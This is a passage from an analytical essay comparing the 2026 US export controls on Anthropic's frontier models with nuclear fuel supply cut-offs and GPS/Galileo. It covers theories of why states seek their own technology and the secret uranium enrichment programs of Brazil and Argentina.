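The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). All the partners were American, according to Chatham House, so American companies that run critical infrastructure regained access to the model while allied governments were still waiting.

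On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 came back the next day with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity work and sent some ordinary coding requests to an older model. Anthropic also agreed to give the government access to models before release. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which of these changes had persuaded officials.

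### A new use of export law

Rozenshtein describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department regularly sends this type of letter to individual chip companies, telling them that they need a license for a particular Chinese customer. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

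Mayer Brown, an American law firm, sees two other new elements. The department treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the Biden administration's rule of January 2025 had covered only weights. The department also treated use over the internet as an export, although in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of American software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

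The legal grounds were also narrower than the order. One of the two provisions the department cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, so it offers little basis for a ban on Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

Lutnick's withdrawal left all of this unsettled, because he based it on the risk that the models "now" presented, not on any doubt about the department's powers. If its reading of the law stands, the department could apply the same reasoning to many other American cloud services.

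### What Europeans asked for

Five days after the order, G7 leaders met the heads of the main AI companies in Évian, France. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that Washington recognized the danger of such models but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies might lose value if they could switch off access like a light. He also explored ways to get the most advanced models to "trusted partners" abroad (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

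The European Commission likewise wanted both better treatment and more independence. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the models raised serious security concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Earlier that month, the Commission had proposed a law to grade cloud and AI services on four levels of sovereignty and security, partly to ensure that no supplier had a kill switch over sensitive public services.

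The French AI and Digital Council saw the order as a step toward the "practical normalisation" of cut-offs. It was less interested in better treatment, and wanted Europe to recruit engineers from abroad and make sure its new data centers did not serve only American companies. It also worried that talk of extreme danger would become an excuse to restrict open models.

Some Europeans thought these reactions misread the order. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe. Shamir (2026) suggests in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that Washington may have wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export law because it was the most readily available tool. The government had also been fighting Anthropic for months over the military's use of the company's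 models.

They are probably right that Europe was not the target, but that is not very reassuring. India could have kept its American fuel by accepting inspections, whereas no European government could have prevented a quarrel between Washington and a company in San Francisco.

### When the developer holds back

A developer can also withhold a model without being ordered to. In November 2026 Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, as its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company also delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

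Customers kept everything they already had, so this was not a cut-off like the one in June. But a government that relies on a foreign developer for its cyberdefense expects to get new models at about the same time as everyone else, which a subscription to today's models does not guarantee. During a pause on general release, the developer can also still choose a few early users.

Amodei wants legislation that would slow AI development. He does not want to stop it, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build AI first. If Congress passed such legislation, foreign customers could find the newest models held back, for reasons many of them might support.

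### Rare and short interruptions

Suppliers can fairly reply that these cases are exceptions. Most countries that import reactor fuel have received it without interruption for decades, and Russia was still delivering enriched uranium to the EU in 2025, three years into the war in Ukraine. No reactor is known to have shut down for lack of fuel in any of the three nuclear cases.

The June order also did little lasting damage. Shamir points out that GPT-5.5 could do most of the same work, that open models were only months behind, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their public services.

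The harm an interruption does depends on the technology. A reactor that refuels every eighteen months would keep running through an eighteen-day gap in deliveries. By contrast, a cloud provider that promises 99.9 percent availability can be down for only about nine hours a year, so the June outage equalled roughly 49 years of allowed downtime. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses which had built the models into their production work had to stop mid-task.

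The outage may also have been short because it hurt Americans. They lost Fable too, and Anthropic could hardly develop its next models while its foreign engineers were barred from the current ones. Once developers can check nationality reliably, a similar order could let Americans keep access, and Washington would be under less pressure to lift it. The exemptions of 26 June were an early sign of this, because they restored Mythos first to American organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff.

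So the record should be fairly reassuring to a government that fears losing its supply altogether, but much less so to one that needs the newest model every day or objects to depending on another government's decision.

### Why suppliers cannot promise continuity

Suppliers want to be able to punish misuse, which gives them a commitment problem. They can't credibly promise to keep supplying when they may later have good reason to stop.

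A supplier will cut off a customer whenever it gains more in safety or political advantage than it loses in sales, penalties and reputation. A treaty with penalties increases the loss and makes a cut-off less likely. To rule out cut-offs entirely, the loss would have to exceed the gain even when a customer was using the model to attack hospitals, and no responsible supplier should accept that. The best arrangement would make the loss large enough to deter a cut-off over a trade dispute but small enough to permit one in an emergency.

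The events of June 2026 show how hard that is to arrange. Sacks thought the danger was grave and Anthropic thought it was trivial, but only the government's estimate counted. Even with advance notice or outside review, the supplier would still have the power to act.

In its protest against the order, Anthropic objected to the procedure and the evidence but said that officials should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent legal process. A foreign customer could therefore still lose access under the system Anthropic prefers, though for better reasons and perhaps with more warning.

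Promises can also fail because the people who make them do not control whether they are kept. The Kennedy administration agreed to fuel Tarapur, but a later Congress changed the terms. Similarly, Anthropic cannot bind the Commerce Department. While preparing to go public, it warned investors that government action could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

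Reversing a decision does not quickly restore trust either. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the order with Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. Washington responded to the leaks with new safeguards for foreigners' data, but the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

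### GPS and Galileo

Europe built its rival to GPS although the United States had never cut off European access to the system. The American military runs GPS and lets anyone use it for free. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so receivers could be wrong by about 100 meters. President Clinton ended the practice, and in 2007 the government said its next generation of satellites would not be able to do it. But the United States could still deny the signal in a particular region during a crisis.

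In 2002, after the United States had stopped blurring the civilian GPS signal, Europe went ahead with its own system, Galileo, over American objections. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances about a technology everyone depends on are "never fully credible", even between friendly countries. They expect the problem to be worse in AI, because private companies also have obligations to their shareholders and creditors.

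Europe built Galileo partly out of distrust, but also to win contracts for its aerospace companies and a share of a growing market. The system cost billions of euros and did not offer its first services until December 2016.

Galileo made Europe only partly independent. The United States can no longer deprive Europe of satellite navigation by restricting GPS, but it can still jam Galileo locally. In 2004 the EU agreed to change the design of Galileo's signal so that American forces could jam it on a battlefield without jamming their own GPS signal.

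## Why states want their own technology: security, prestige and identity

Europe built Galileo because it distrusted the United States over GPS and because it wanted contracts for its aerospace companies. A fully reliable American promise about GPS would have addressed only the distrust. Offers of nuclear fuel or AI access likewise work only if they give the recipient what it wants. Most research on what states want from nuclear technology has asked why some of them built the bomb.

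### Three explanations of the bomb

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) compares three models. In the security model, a state builds weapons because a rival threatens it and it cannot count on an ally. In the domestic politics model, the weapons serve people inside the state, such as nuclear scientists, officers or politicians who need votes. In the norms model, the weapons are a symbol that a modern or powerful state is supposed to have. Sagan finds that each model explains some cases well and others badly.

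Sagan thinks domestic politics explains India's 1974 nuclear test better than the security model does, though he admits that the evidence is not proof. The security model would treat the test as a response to China's first bomb test in 1964. But American intelligence had thought India could test by about 1968, and India neither rushed to build a weapon nor consistently sought protection from a nuclear power. Its officials spent the decade arguing with each other. Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy agency, lobbied for the bomb with an estimate of under $21 million for fifty bombs, which left out the cost of the reactors. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the test, the defense minister learned of the decision only ten days before the test, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Her government was unpopular and was breaking a rail strike at the time, and public support for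 her rose by a third within a month.

South Africa seems to have begun developing nuclear explosives before it had a military purpose for them. Research began in 1971, and the scientists said they had originally wanted the explosives for mining. The prime minister approved building them in 1974. The first device was too large for an aircraft to carry, which suggests that nobody had consulted the air force. F. W. de Klerk, the country's last white president, said South Africa had armed itself against Soviet expansion, particularly after Cuban troops arrived in Angola, but they arrived in October 1975, after the programme had been approved.

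Sagan's main case for the norms model is France. Its government started secret weapons research in December 1954, two years before the Suez crisis that supposedly showed it needed a bomb. West Germany, Italy and Sweden faced much the same Soviet threat but did not build a bomb. Under a 1951 French plan, the purpose of nuclear development was to ensure that "in 10 years' time France will still be an important country".

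By the 1990s the NPT had changed what counted as prestigious. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons in 1991 and gave them all up by 1996. Western money and pressure mattered, but so did the fact that joining the treaty made Ukraine look like a respectable new state, when keeping the weapons would have made it resemble North Korea and Iraq.

A more recent article, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, replies that security considerations underlie both the politics and the norms. This claim is hard to disprove, because almost any government can point to a threat. Sagan complained that scholars often start from a decision and work backward to the threat that "must" have caused it. Comparing France with its neighbors, as he did, is a better method because it holds the threat roughly constant.

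The models apply to civilian technology to different degrees. Threats from rivals can explain a civilian enrichment plant only through latency. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons might deter an attacker: it could respond by building a bomb, strike back later once it had one, or leave the attacker unsure how far it had got. The same capability can also invite a preventive attack, as *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) notes. Domestic politics applies more directly, because civilian nuclear agencies are among the lobbies Sagan describes. In his account, India's struggling nuclear power industry allied with supporters of a bomb to justify its budget. The norms model applies most directly, since Sagan illustrates it with civilian examples. He says Malawi and Nepal set up national airlines because their leaders believed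 that modern states have them.

### Proud leaders and French reactors

The political scientist Jacques Hymans shifted attention from states to individual leaders in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). He coded leaders' speeches to measure how hostile they thought relations with their nation's main rival were and how highly they ranked their nation against it. He argues that the leaders who want the bomb are "oppositional nationalists", who feel both fear and pride. This helps explain why a country's nuclear policy can change while its enemies stay the same. India, for example, tested nuclear weapons in 1998, within weeks of Atal Bihari Vajpayee becoming prime minister.

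Hymans's "sportsmanlike nationalists" are more relevant to civilian technology. These leaders are proud of their nation but do not see its rival as a mortal enemy, so they want their country to master nuclear technology but have little interest in a bomb. They also resent treaties that give other states a higher rank. Hymans puts Argentina's leaders in this group. Outsiders find it hard to distinguish such leaders' nuclear programs from weapons programs, because both involve an enrichment plant and a government that objects to foreign conditions. Guaranteed fuel would not persuade either kind of leader to give up the plant.

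The historian Gabrielle Hecht studied civilian reactors in *The Radiance of France* (1998). After the war, French engineers developed a reactor that ran on natural uranium, so France did not need enriched uranium from the United States. The atomic energy commission favored versions suited to making plutonium, while the state power company wanted them suited to making electricity. Each organization presented its reactors as an expression of what France should be, and admirers compared them to cathedrals and châteaux. Hecht argues that the engineers built political aims into the reactors' design.

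Yet in 1969 the government dropped the French design for an American one that the power company considered cheaper. French firms built it under license, adapted it and came to present it as French. National pride had supported the original design but did not depend on it. A state that wants its own technology might therefore accept a foreign one if its engineers can build and modify it, though few countries have an industry as capable as France's.

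### What each motive would buy

These accounts can help predict what a state would buy and which offers it would accept. A state may also want a program mainly to trade it away. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how West Germany and Japan used nuclear energy investments in the 1960s to press Washington for stronger security commitments, though it finds that this works only in very specific circumstances. Other states may want to make money, or may simply have been persuaded by a vendor.

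| Motive | What the state would buy | Substitute it might accept | Reaction to a supply guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military threat | Capacity with military uses, out of foreign reach | A credible alliance | Takes the supply and keeps its own program |
| Fear of a cut-off | Stocks and second suppliers, then perhaps a plant | A reserve the supplier does not control | Accepts, if the guarantee is credible |
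| Domestic interests | Long projects for existing laboratories | Other well-paid work for the same people | The finance ministry approves and the laboratories object |
| Prestige | Something visible that leading states have | Another mark of rank | Little interest; may resent being treated as a customer |
| National identity | Technology its people can call their own | A foreign design that local engineers adapt | Refuses if the price is giving up its own work |
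| Bargaining leverage | A visible program that it could stop | Security commitments or aid | Treats it as an opening offer |
| Commercial gain | Products it can export | A production license or a share in a foreign firm | Compares prices |
| Vendor promotion | Whatever the vendor sells | A rival vendor's package | Accepts if the vendor recommends it |

Sagan proposed several such substitutes, including civilian research money for weapons scientists. He also suggested offering Japan, Germany and India permanent seats on the UN Security Council if they stayed non-nuclear. But he warned that a policy that weakens one motive for acquiring nuclear weapons can strengthen another. An American threat to use nuclear weapons first in an ally's defense reassures the ally, but it also shows ambitious states that great powers make nuclear threats. Fuel banks have a milder version of this problem, because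 strict conditions on who may draw fuel reassure suppliers but could offend a government that wants to be treated as an equal.

### Which states enrich or reprocess

Researchers have used statistics to try to identify which characteristics are common among states that have acquired these technologies. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) count 32 states that have had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. Ten of them built nuclear weapons, another 17 had a weapons program at some point, and only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had one.

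These numbers slightly exaggerate the military connection. A state cannot make its own bomb without enriching uranium or separating plutonium, so the ten nuclear-armed states had to be on the list. Even among the other 22, 77 percent had a weapons program at some time. But a past program does not show why a state built a particular plant, which it may have done decades later.

Whitlark and Mehta also ran a cross-country statistical analysis, which was still under review when they described it. They found that long-running rivalries, alliances and economic capacity drove states toward the technology, and that energy consumption and worries about access to energy markets generally did not. If they are right, most states that enriched or reprocessed did not do so mainly because they were worried about fuel.

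The role of alliances is less clear. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney, 2019), an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, summarizes an earlier study by the same pair, which found that nuclear-armed rivals and industrial capacity made a state more likely to acquire the technology, while a powerful ally's protection made little difference. Neither result supports the idea that an alliance will satisfy a state that wants an enrichment plant. The earlier study also found that large oil consumers were more likely to pursue the technology, so energy may matter a little after all.

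McKinney used a dataset of plants from 1939 to 2012 to model whether states copy their neighbors. In many of the models, having a nuclear-armed neighbor raised the odds that a state would build a plant, and the effect was statistically significant. A neighbor with a commercial-scale plant and no nuclear weapons also seemed to raise the odds, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

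Horschig (2018), in *Potential Nuclear Proliferators*, found that national power, military spending and the number of military personnel best predicted which states became latent nuclear powers. This fits the security model, but large, rich states also have more scientists, bigger industries and greater ambitions. Regressions like these show which states could develop the technology more reliably than they show why those states wanted it.

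States with nuclear energy programs have not been significantly more likely to seek weapons, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Demand for nuclear electricity is also hard to predict. *Motivating factors of states seeking to acquire civil nuclear programs*, from NSSPI, a research institute at Texas A&M University, describes a model of 86 states in which five variables explained 53 percent of the variation in their reliance on nuclear power.

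In preliminary work, Whitlark, Mehta and two colleagues also found no clear evidence that sanctions, diplomacy or force make states give up enrichment or reprocessing. Suppliers may therefore have more influence before a state builds a plant than afterward.

### What governments say about AI

National AI programs are too new for comparable statistics to exist, so analysts rely mostly on official strategies. Chatham House finds six motives in them: national security, economic growth, better public services, advantage from the rivalry between the United States and China, national values, and domination of the most advanced AI, which only the two superpowers pursue. CSET uses three broader categories: national interest, technological sovereignty (control over data and infrastructure) and soft power.

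| Country | Main motive, according to CSET | What Chatham House emphasizes | What the country still gets from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | National interest | Security, regime stability and the frontier | Some semiconductor technology |
| France | Technological sovereignty | Leading research in a few useful fields | American chips |
| India | All three | Welfare, farming, health and local languages | American chips and cloud services |
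| Singapore | Soft power | Efficient public services | American and Chinese cloud services |

The two readings differ most on Singapore, which has paid for SEA-LION, a family of open models designed for Southeast Asian languages. CSET treats this as part of a bid for influence, while Chatham House treats it as an effort to serve the region's languages and cultures. Both could be true, since a model that neighboring countries find useful would also raise Singapore's standing.

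Governments write their strategies for voters, investors and allies, so they tend to give respectable reasons. Prestige is easier to see in the targets they set. Vietnam's 2021 strategy aims for a place among Southeast Asia's top four countries in AI by 2030, and Saudi Arabia wants to be a global leader by the same year. Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore all hope to become leading AI hubs. Shared access cannot satisfy these ambitions, because a service that every country receives does not raise any country's rank.

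Japan's reasons for wanting its own AI include a sharp fall in its working population. Imported AI could help with that just as well. CSET likewise observes that countries behind the frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly than about sovereignty.

Imitation and salesmanship would both lead countries with different needs to adopt similar programs, but the timing helps distinguish between the two explanations. Germany called for AI "Made in Germany" in 2018 and Vietnam published its strategy in 2021, both before Nvidia's sovereignty campaign. Nvidia may still have shaped what governments bought, since it later signed agreements in Vietnam and Japan. Vendors also adapt their message to the customer. OpenAI promotes its program for foreign governments as a way to build on "democratic AI rails", though its first official partner was the UAE, a federation of monarchies.

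### Price, quality and military users

A government's spending is better evidence of its motives than its statements are. If a state wants its own enrichment plant only as insurance against a fuel cut-off, the extra cost should not exceed the loss it expects to avoid. Enrichment for a large reactor cost roughly $15 million a year at 2005 prices. If a domestic plant doubled that, the state would pay an extra $15 million a year to protect about 7.9 million megawatt-hours of electricity, worth around $390 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. That is worth paying only if the state would otherwise expect to lose a full year's output at least once every 26 years or so. No reactor is known to have shut down for lack of fuel in the best-known nuclear cut-offs, and a fuel stockpile would be cheaper, so a government that pays double probably wants more than insurance.

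A state may have reasons for wanting a technology that its price does not reflect. Pochon notes that reprocessing used nuclear fuel is so expensive that only France has adopted it on a large scale. Britain still supports new reactors, although Johnstone and Stirling (2021) consider renewable energy cheaper. They conclude that a key reason is to preserve skills and suppliers for Britain's nuclear submarines. Their report comes from a group that campaigns against military influence on science. If they are right, British energy policy also serves a military need and a domestic industry, and a cheaper source of electricity would not replace nuclear power.

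The equivalent sign in AI is a government that builds a weaker model when it could download a better one for free. Overall scores can mislead about which model is better. Spain's Alia works in Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque, and a model that trails on general tests could still be the best one for a Basque town hall. The better comparison is between the national model and a leading open model adapted to the same language. If the adapted model does the job better and the government still insists on training its own from scratch, identity, prestige or the interests of its laboratories are more likely explanations than public service.

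The security motive is clearer among military users. Israel invests in military robotics and autonomous warfare, and Britain's 2025 defense review treats advanced AI as essential to the next generation of weapons. But Britain's plan combines publicly controlled computing power with private data centers in Britain and capacity run by foreign partners, as one would expect of a state that wants to protect its most sensitive work and is content to import the rest.

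Names and ceremonies are the weakest evidence of why a state wants its own technology. Indonesia promotes Sahabat-AI, the models it developed with Nvidia's help, as "built by Indonesians for Indonesians". A patriotic name is free, and a government would probably choose one whatever its reasons. A launch is better evidence if officials then fail to pay for the computing power to run the model, because that suggests they mainly wanted the launch.

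Sometimes even insiders cannot identify the motive. Indira Gandhi asked no questions at the secret meetings before India's 1974 test and never explained why she approved it. She later denied that domestic politics had influenced her, but acknowledged that the test "would have been useful for elections". Scientists who had pushed for the test said afterward that nobody could know why she had decided to go ahead.

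A supplier can still learn about a state's motives by offering exactly what the state says it needs. If a state that complains only about cut-offs turns down a reserve held outside the supplier's control, it either distrusts the arrangement or wants more than a steady supply. The supplier can test for distrust by improving the terms, such as by letting the state choose who holds the reserve. If the state refuses again, a better guarantee is unlikely to change its mind.

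## Brazil's and Argentina's secret enrichment programs

In the late 1970s, the Carter administration offered to guarantee Brazil's reactor fuel if Brazil postponed enrichment and reprocessing indefinitely. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil's Nuclear Kaleidoscope* (2014), Togzhan Kassenova quotes a letter that the foreign minister, Antonio Azeredo da Silveira, wrote to President Ernesto Geisel about the offer. Silveira objected that the guarantee covered only part of the planned program, and that nobody could predict what conditions the supplier might add later. He also complained that Brazil would make huge investments only to end up "in a permanent situation of dependence".

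Better terms might have met his first two objections, but not the third. Brazil turned the offer down and then enriched uranium in secret, as Argentina also did. Both countries were under military rule and had refused to sign the NPT, yet neither built a bomb. Their programs are therefore a useful test of the claim that states want enrichment for independence and not only for weapons.

### The method West Germany could sell

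Brazil tried to buy enrichment equipment long before any supplier proved unreliable. In 1952 President Getúlio Vargas approved a plan to import every stage of nuclear energy production, and Brazil negotiated to buy centrifuges from West Germany despite American opposition, according to an overview from the Wilson Center. In 1967 a military government formally decided to develop the whole fuel cycle. Argentina's progress was one of several reasons, but Kassenova thinks the main one was that nuclear technology symbolized modernity.

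Brazil ordered its first nuclear power station, Angra 1, from Westinghouse in 1971, with a US guarantee of enriched fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission withdrew that guarantee when it stopped taking new orders in 1974. The withdrawal ended Brazil's talks with Westinghouse about a $10 billion contract for up to twelve more reactors. Carlos Feu Alvim, a Brazilian nuclear official, said the country learned "the importance of autonomy" from the episode. But the 1967 decision shows that Brazil already wanted autonomy, so the American cut-off strengthened an existing demand.

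In 1975 West Germany agreed to build up to eight reactors in Brazil and to transfer the full fuel cycle. Both superpowers pressed West Germany not to hand over enrichment technology, and it compromised by offering only the jet-nozzle method, which nobody had yet used on an industrial scale. A jet-nozzle plant mixes uranium hexafluoride with a large amount of hydrogen or helium and blows the mixture at high speed around a tight curve. The heavier molecules swing wider, and a sharp edge splits the stream in two. Pumping so much extra gas uses a lot of electricity and produces waste heat that the plant must remove.

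An official estimate from 1986, cited in Renata Dalaqua's history of Brazil's centrifuges, put the cost of the country's jet-nozzle plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, at $280 million. Alvim said the technology did not work well and would have been uneconomical even at its best. After fifteen years of cooperation with West Germany, Brazil had an unfinished reactor and a failed enrichment program, according to an older Carnegie Endowment account. Brazil had accepted international safeguards on the facilities in exchange for that cooperation. For a state that wants capability at home, the deal is a warning that suppliers may agree to sell a technology because it is unlikely to work.

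### The navy's centrifuges

By the end of the 1970s, the Brazilian armed forces had given up on the West German route and persuaded the government to start a second, secret program. Each service had its own project. The air force tried to enrich uranium with lasers, and the army worked on a graphite reactor that could have made plutonium. The navy chose centrifuges to enrich uranium for a nuclear-powered submarine.

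Only the navy succeeded. About 60 engineers and 120 technicians worked on its part of the program at a research institute in São Paulo. They had two centrifuges by 1981 and were running nine by 1984. João Roberto Martins Filho, a Brazilian defense analyst, told Kassenova that the navy hurried because it sensed that military rule was ending.

Military rule ended in 1985, but the navy's program continued. On 4 September 1987 the first civilian president, José Sarney, announced that Brazil could enrich uranium. Critics call the secret program "parallel", while the people who worked on it call it "autonomous", although its technology was not entirely Brazilian. Dalaqua notes that the program imported centrifuge parts and 200 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride from China, and that its developers may have learned something from obsolete centrifuges bought in the 1950s. World Nuclear News' *Brazil's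 Angra plant to get domestic fuel* describes the navy's design as developed in Brazil but very similar to Urenco's.

### Argentina avoids enriched fuel, then makes it

Argentina first sought independence by choosing reactors that ran on natural uranium, which it mines, and so did not need enrichment. Its first power reactor, bought from West Germany, started up in 1974 and was the first in Latin America. It bought a second from Canada. These reactors need heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, so Argentina still relied on imports until it could make its own. They are also well suited to producing plutonium, and in 1978 Argentina announced a pilot plant to extract it from used fuel.

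That year Argentina also secretly began building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The project looked suspicious when it was revealed, because Argentina's power stations did not need enriched uranium. The government said that research reactors did need it, and that the United States had stopped supplying it after tightening its export law in 1978. Argentina also hoped to sell research reactors abroad, which would be easier if it could supply the fuel.

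Pilcaniyeu used gaseous diffusion, an older method than the centrifuge. Pumps push uranium hexafluoride through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. The molecules have masses of 349 and 352, so a single pass can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most √(352/349), or about 1.0043. Enriching natural uranium to 4 percent uranium-235 multiplies that ratio by about 5.8, which takes at least 410 passes. The method needs long rows of pumps and a lot of power, but no fast-spinning machinery.

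Argentina's military government announced its success in enriching uranium on 18 November 1983, less than a month before the elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office. Pilcaniyeu's planned capacity was about 20,000 SWU a year, less than a seventh of what one large reactor needs, but the plant worked unreliably and produced very little.

### How much the bomb had to do with it

Jacques Hymans (2009) argues in *Argentina's nuclear ambition* that it is hard to find any significant figure in Argentine politics who wanted a bomb. He describes the country's presidents, both elected and military, as sportsmanlike nationalists who thought an Argentine bomb would be strategically absurd. He also finds that until the 1990s outside pressure mainly made Argentina keener to acquire the technologies that Washington wanted to deny it.

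*Argentina and the Bomb* (2000) disputes this view in a reply to Julio Carasales, an Argentine ambassador who had made a similar case in an academic journal. It concedes that no government decree ordered a weapon and that a national consensus against one gradually formed. But it says that concluding there was never a weapons program "stretches credulity." American intelligence agencies could not settle the matter at the time. After Argentina lost the Falklands war to Britain in 1982, a special estimate held by the University of Maryland Digital Archive acknowledged "great uncertainty" about the country's intentions.

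Two other explanations do not assume an intent to build a bomb. Diego Hurtado, in *Semi-periphery and capital-intensive advanced technologies*, argues that the United States used the fear of proliferation to protect a few exporters from new competitors. If so, foreign suspicions of Argentina are poor evidence of its intentions. Sheinin (2005), in *Nuclear Development and the Shaping of an Independent Argentine Foreign Policy, 1950-1990*, quotes the political scientist Etel Solingen, who called Argentina's nuclear commission a "maverick agency" that exploited political chaos to impose its own agenda. Such an agency, with some two dozen companies associated with it, could have wanted an enrichment plant mainly to sustain itself.

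Hymans is probably right that no Argentine government set out to build a bomb, because no sign of such a decision has surfaced in half a century of changing regimes. It is harder to rule out that some officers liked having the option to build one.

Some Brazilian officers certainly wanted a nuclear weapon. The air force dug deep shafts in the Cachimbo mountains, presumably for nuclear tests. Brazilian newspapers were writing about the site by August 1986, and President Fernando Collor had a shaft sealed in September 1990. According to the historian Matias Spektor, the military offered the country's leaders the option of a weapon at least three times. The historians Carlo Patti and Rodrigo Mallea traced the offers to groups in the air force.

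Brazil's leaders never approved a bomb. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, adds that the navy, which won the struggle for money and control, argued against weapons. Brazil also turned down sensitive nuclear help from South Africa in the late 1970s. Patti (2018), in *The forbidden cooperation*, attributes that refusal to political and technological reasons, so it is only weak evidence of restraint.

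Brazil had an official, non-weapons reason to dig a test shaft, since it maintained its claim to civil nuclear explosives until 1991. In any case, the air force had nothing to put in the shafts. One weapon takes about 5,000 SWU, and the navy's nine centrifuges would have needed more than fifty years to produce that, even at a generous 10 SWU each per year.

These findings come largely from documents that historians have only recently been able to read. According to a review in Connections, Patti spent twelve years in archives in eight countries for his book on Brazil's nuclear history. The record may still have gaps, since only four-star admirals knew about every part of the navy's work. On the present evidence, Brazil's leaders tolerated a faction that wanted a bomb but put most of their money into the navy, which wanted a nuclear submarine. That was also a military project, so in Brazil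 autonomy never meant purely civilian use.

### Rivals who inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina watched each other's nuclear progress closely, and each had reason to fear that the other might secretly build a bomb. But neither saw the other as a serious military threat, and they had the same complaint about suppliers. When Washington tried to stop Brazil's deal with West Germany, Argentina's ambassador to Canada told his Brazilian counterpart that Argentina should support the deal, because its own program would be next.

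Argentina and Brazil could not cooperate formally until 1979, when they and Paraguay settled a dispute over a dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building on a shared river. The two military governments signed a nuclear agreement the following year. Kassenova uses this agreement to correct the usual story that democracy brought the rivals together, though elected presidents did take cooperation much further. In 1985 Presidents Alfonsín of Argentina and Sarney of Brazil signed a joint declaration that described cooperation as a way to cope with "growing difficulties" in buying nuclear equipment and materials. In July 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney later showed him the Brazilian navy's plant.

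In 1991 the two countries formally agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. ABACC started with military sites that the IAEA could not enter. Alvim, its first Brazilian secretary, recalled that agreeing on inspection methods with the navy "was not an easy discussion". An agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA took effect in 1994 and brought in international inspectors as well.

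Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and neither had to give up enrichment. Some Brazilian experts still think joining was a mistake. Antonio Jorge Ramalho, a government adviser, said Brazil got nothing positive from it and would face pressure to accept still more inspections.

ABACC shows that two states can keep enrichment without alarming each other, if each can see what the other is doing. But its inspectors check only the sites and materials that the governments declare. They would have no authority to inspect a hidden plant, and both countries built their first enrichment plants in secret.

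### Panels around the centrifuges

Brazil's most serious dispute with the IAEA was over a new centrifuge plant at Resende, where the state fuel company, Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), was preparing to enrich uranium on machines leased from the navy. In 2004 Brazil put up panels that partly hid the centrifuges from IAEA inspectors, saying it had to protect commercial secrets.

Inspectors need to check how much uranium enters and leaves the plant, how enriched it is, and whether anyone has changed the pipes to make weapon-grade material. They can do this without knowing how a centrifuge works. But an expert who saw the machines' size and shape could learn something about their performance. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, thought Brazil's argument for the panels was weak, because the casing normally hides a centrifuge's sensitive parts. The panels could also have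 hidden any resemblance to a foreign design.

The quarrel was made worse by its timing, because President Bush had just proposed that no new state should get enrichment equipment, and inspectors were investigating Iran's centrifuges. If Brazil could put up screens, Iran could ask to do the same. But the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, said on a visit to Brazil that October that Brazil could not be compared to Iran. The IAEA and Brazil settled the dispute that autumn by agreeing that inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not all of the machines.

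Brazil also refused the Additional Protocol, which would let the IAEA look for undeclared sites. Kassenova heard several reasons for this. Brazilian officials object to accepting more controls while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. They fear industrial espionage, and they worry that inspections at two to twenty-four hours' notice could reveal where a submarine was. They also say ABACC is enough. Brazil and Argentina obtained the temporary exception for regional inspection systems in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 criteria. A Brazilian official said his government saw no obligation to sign the protocol later.

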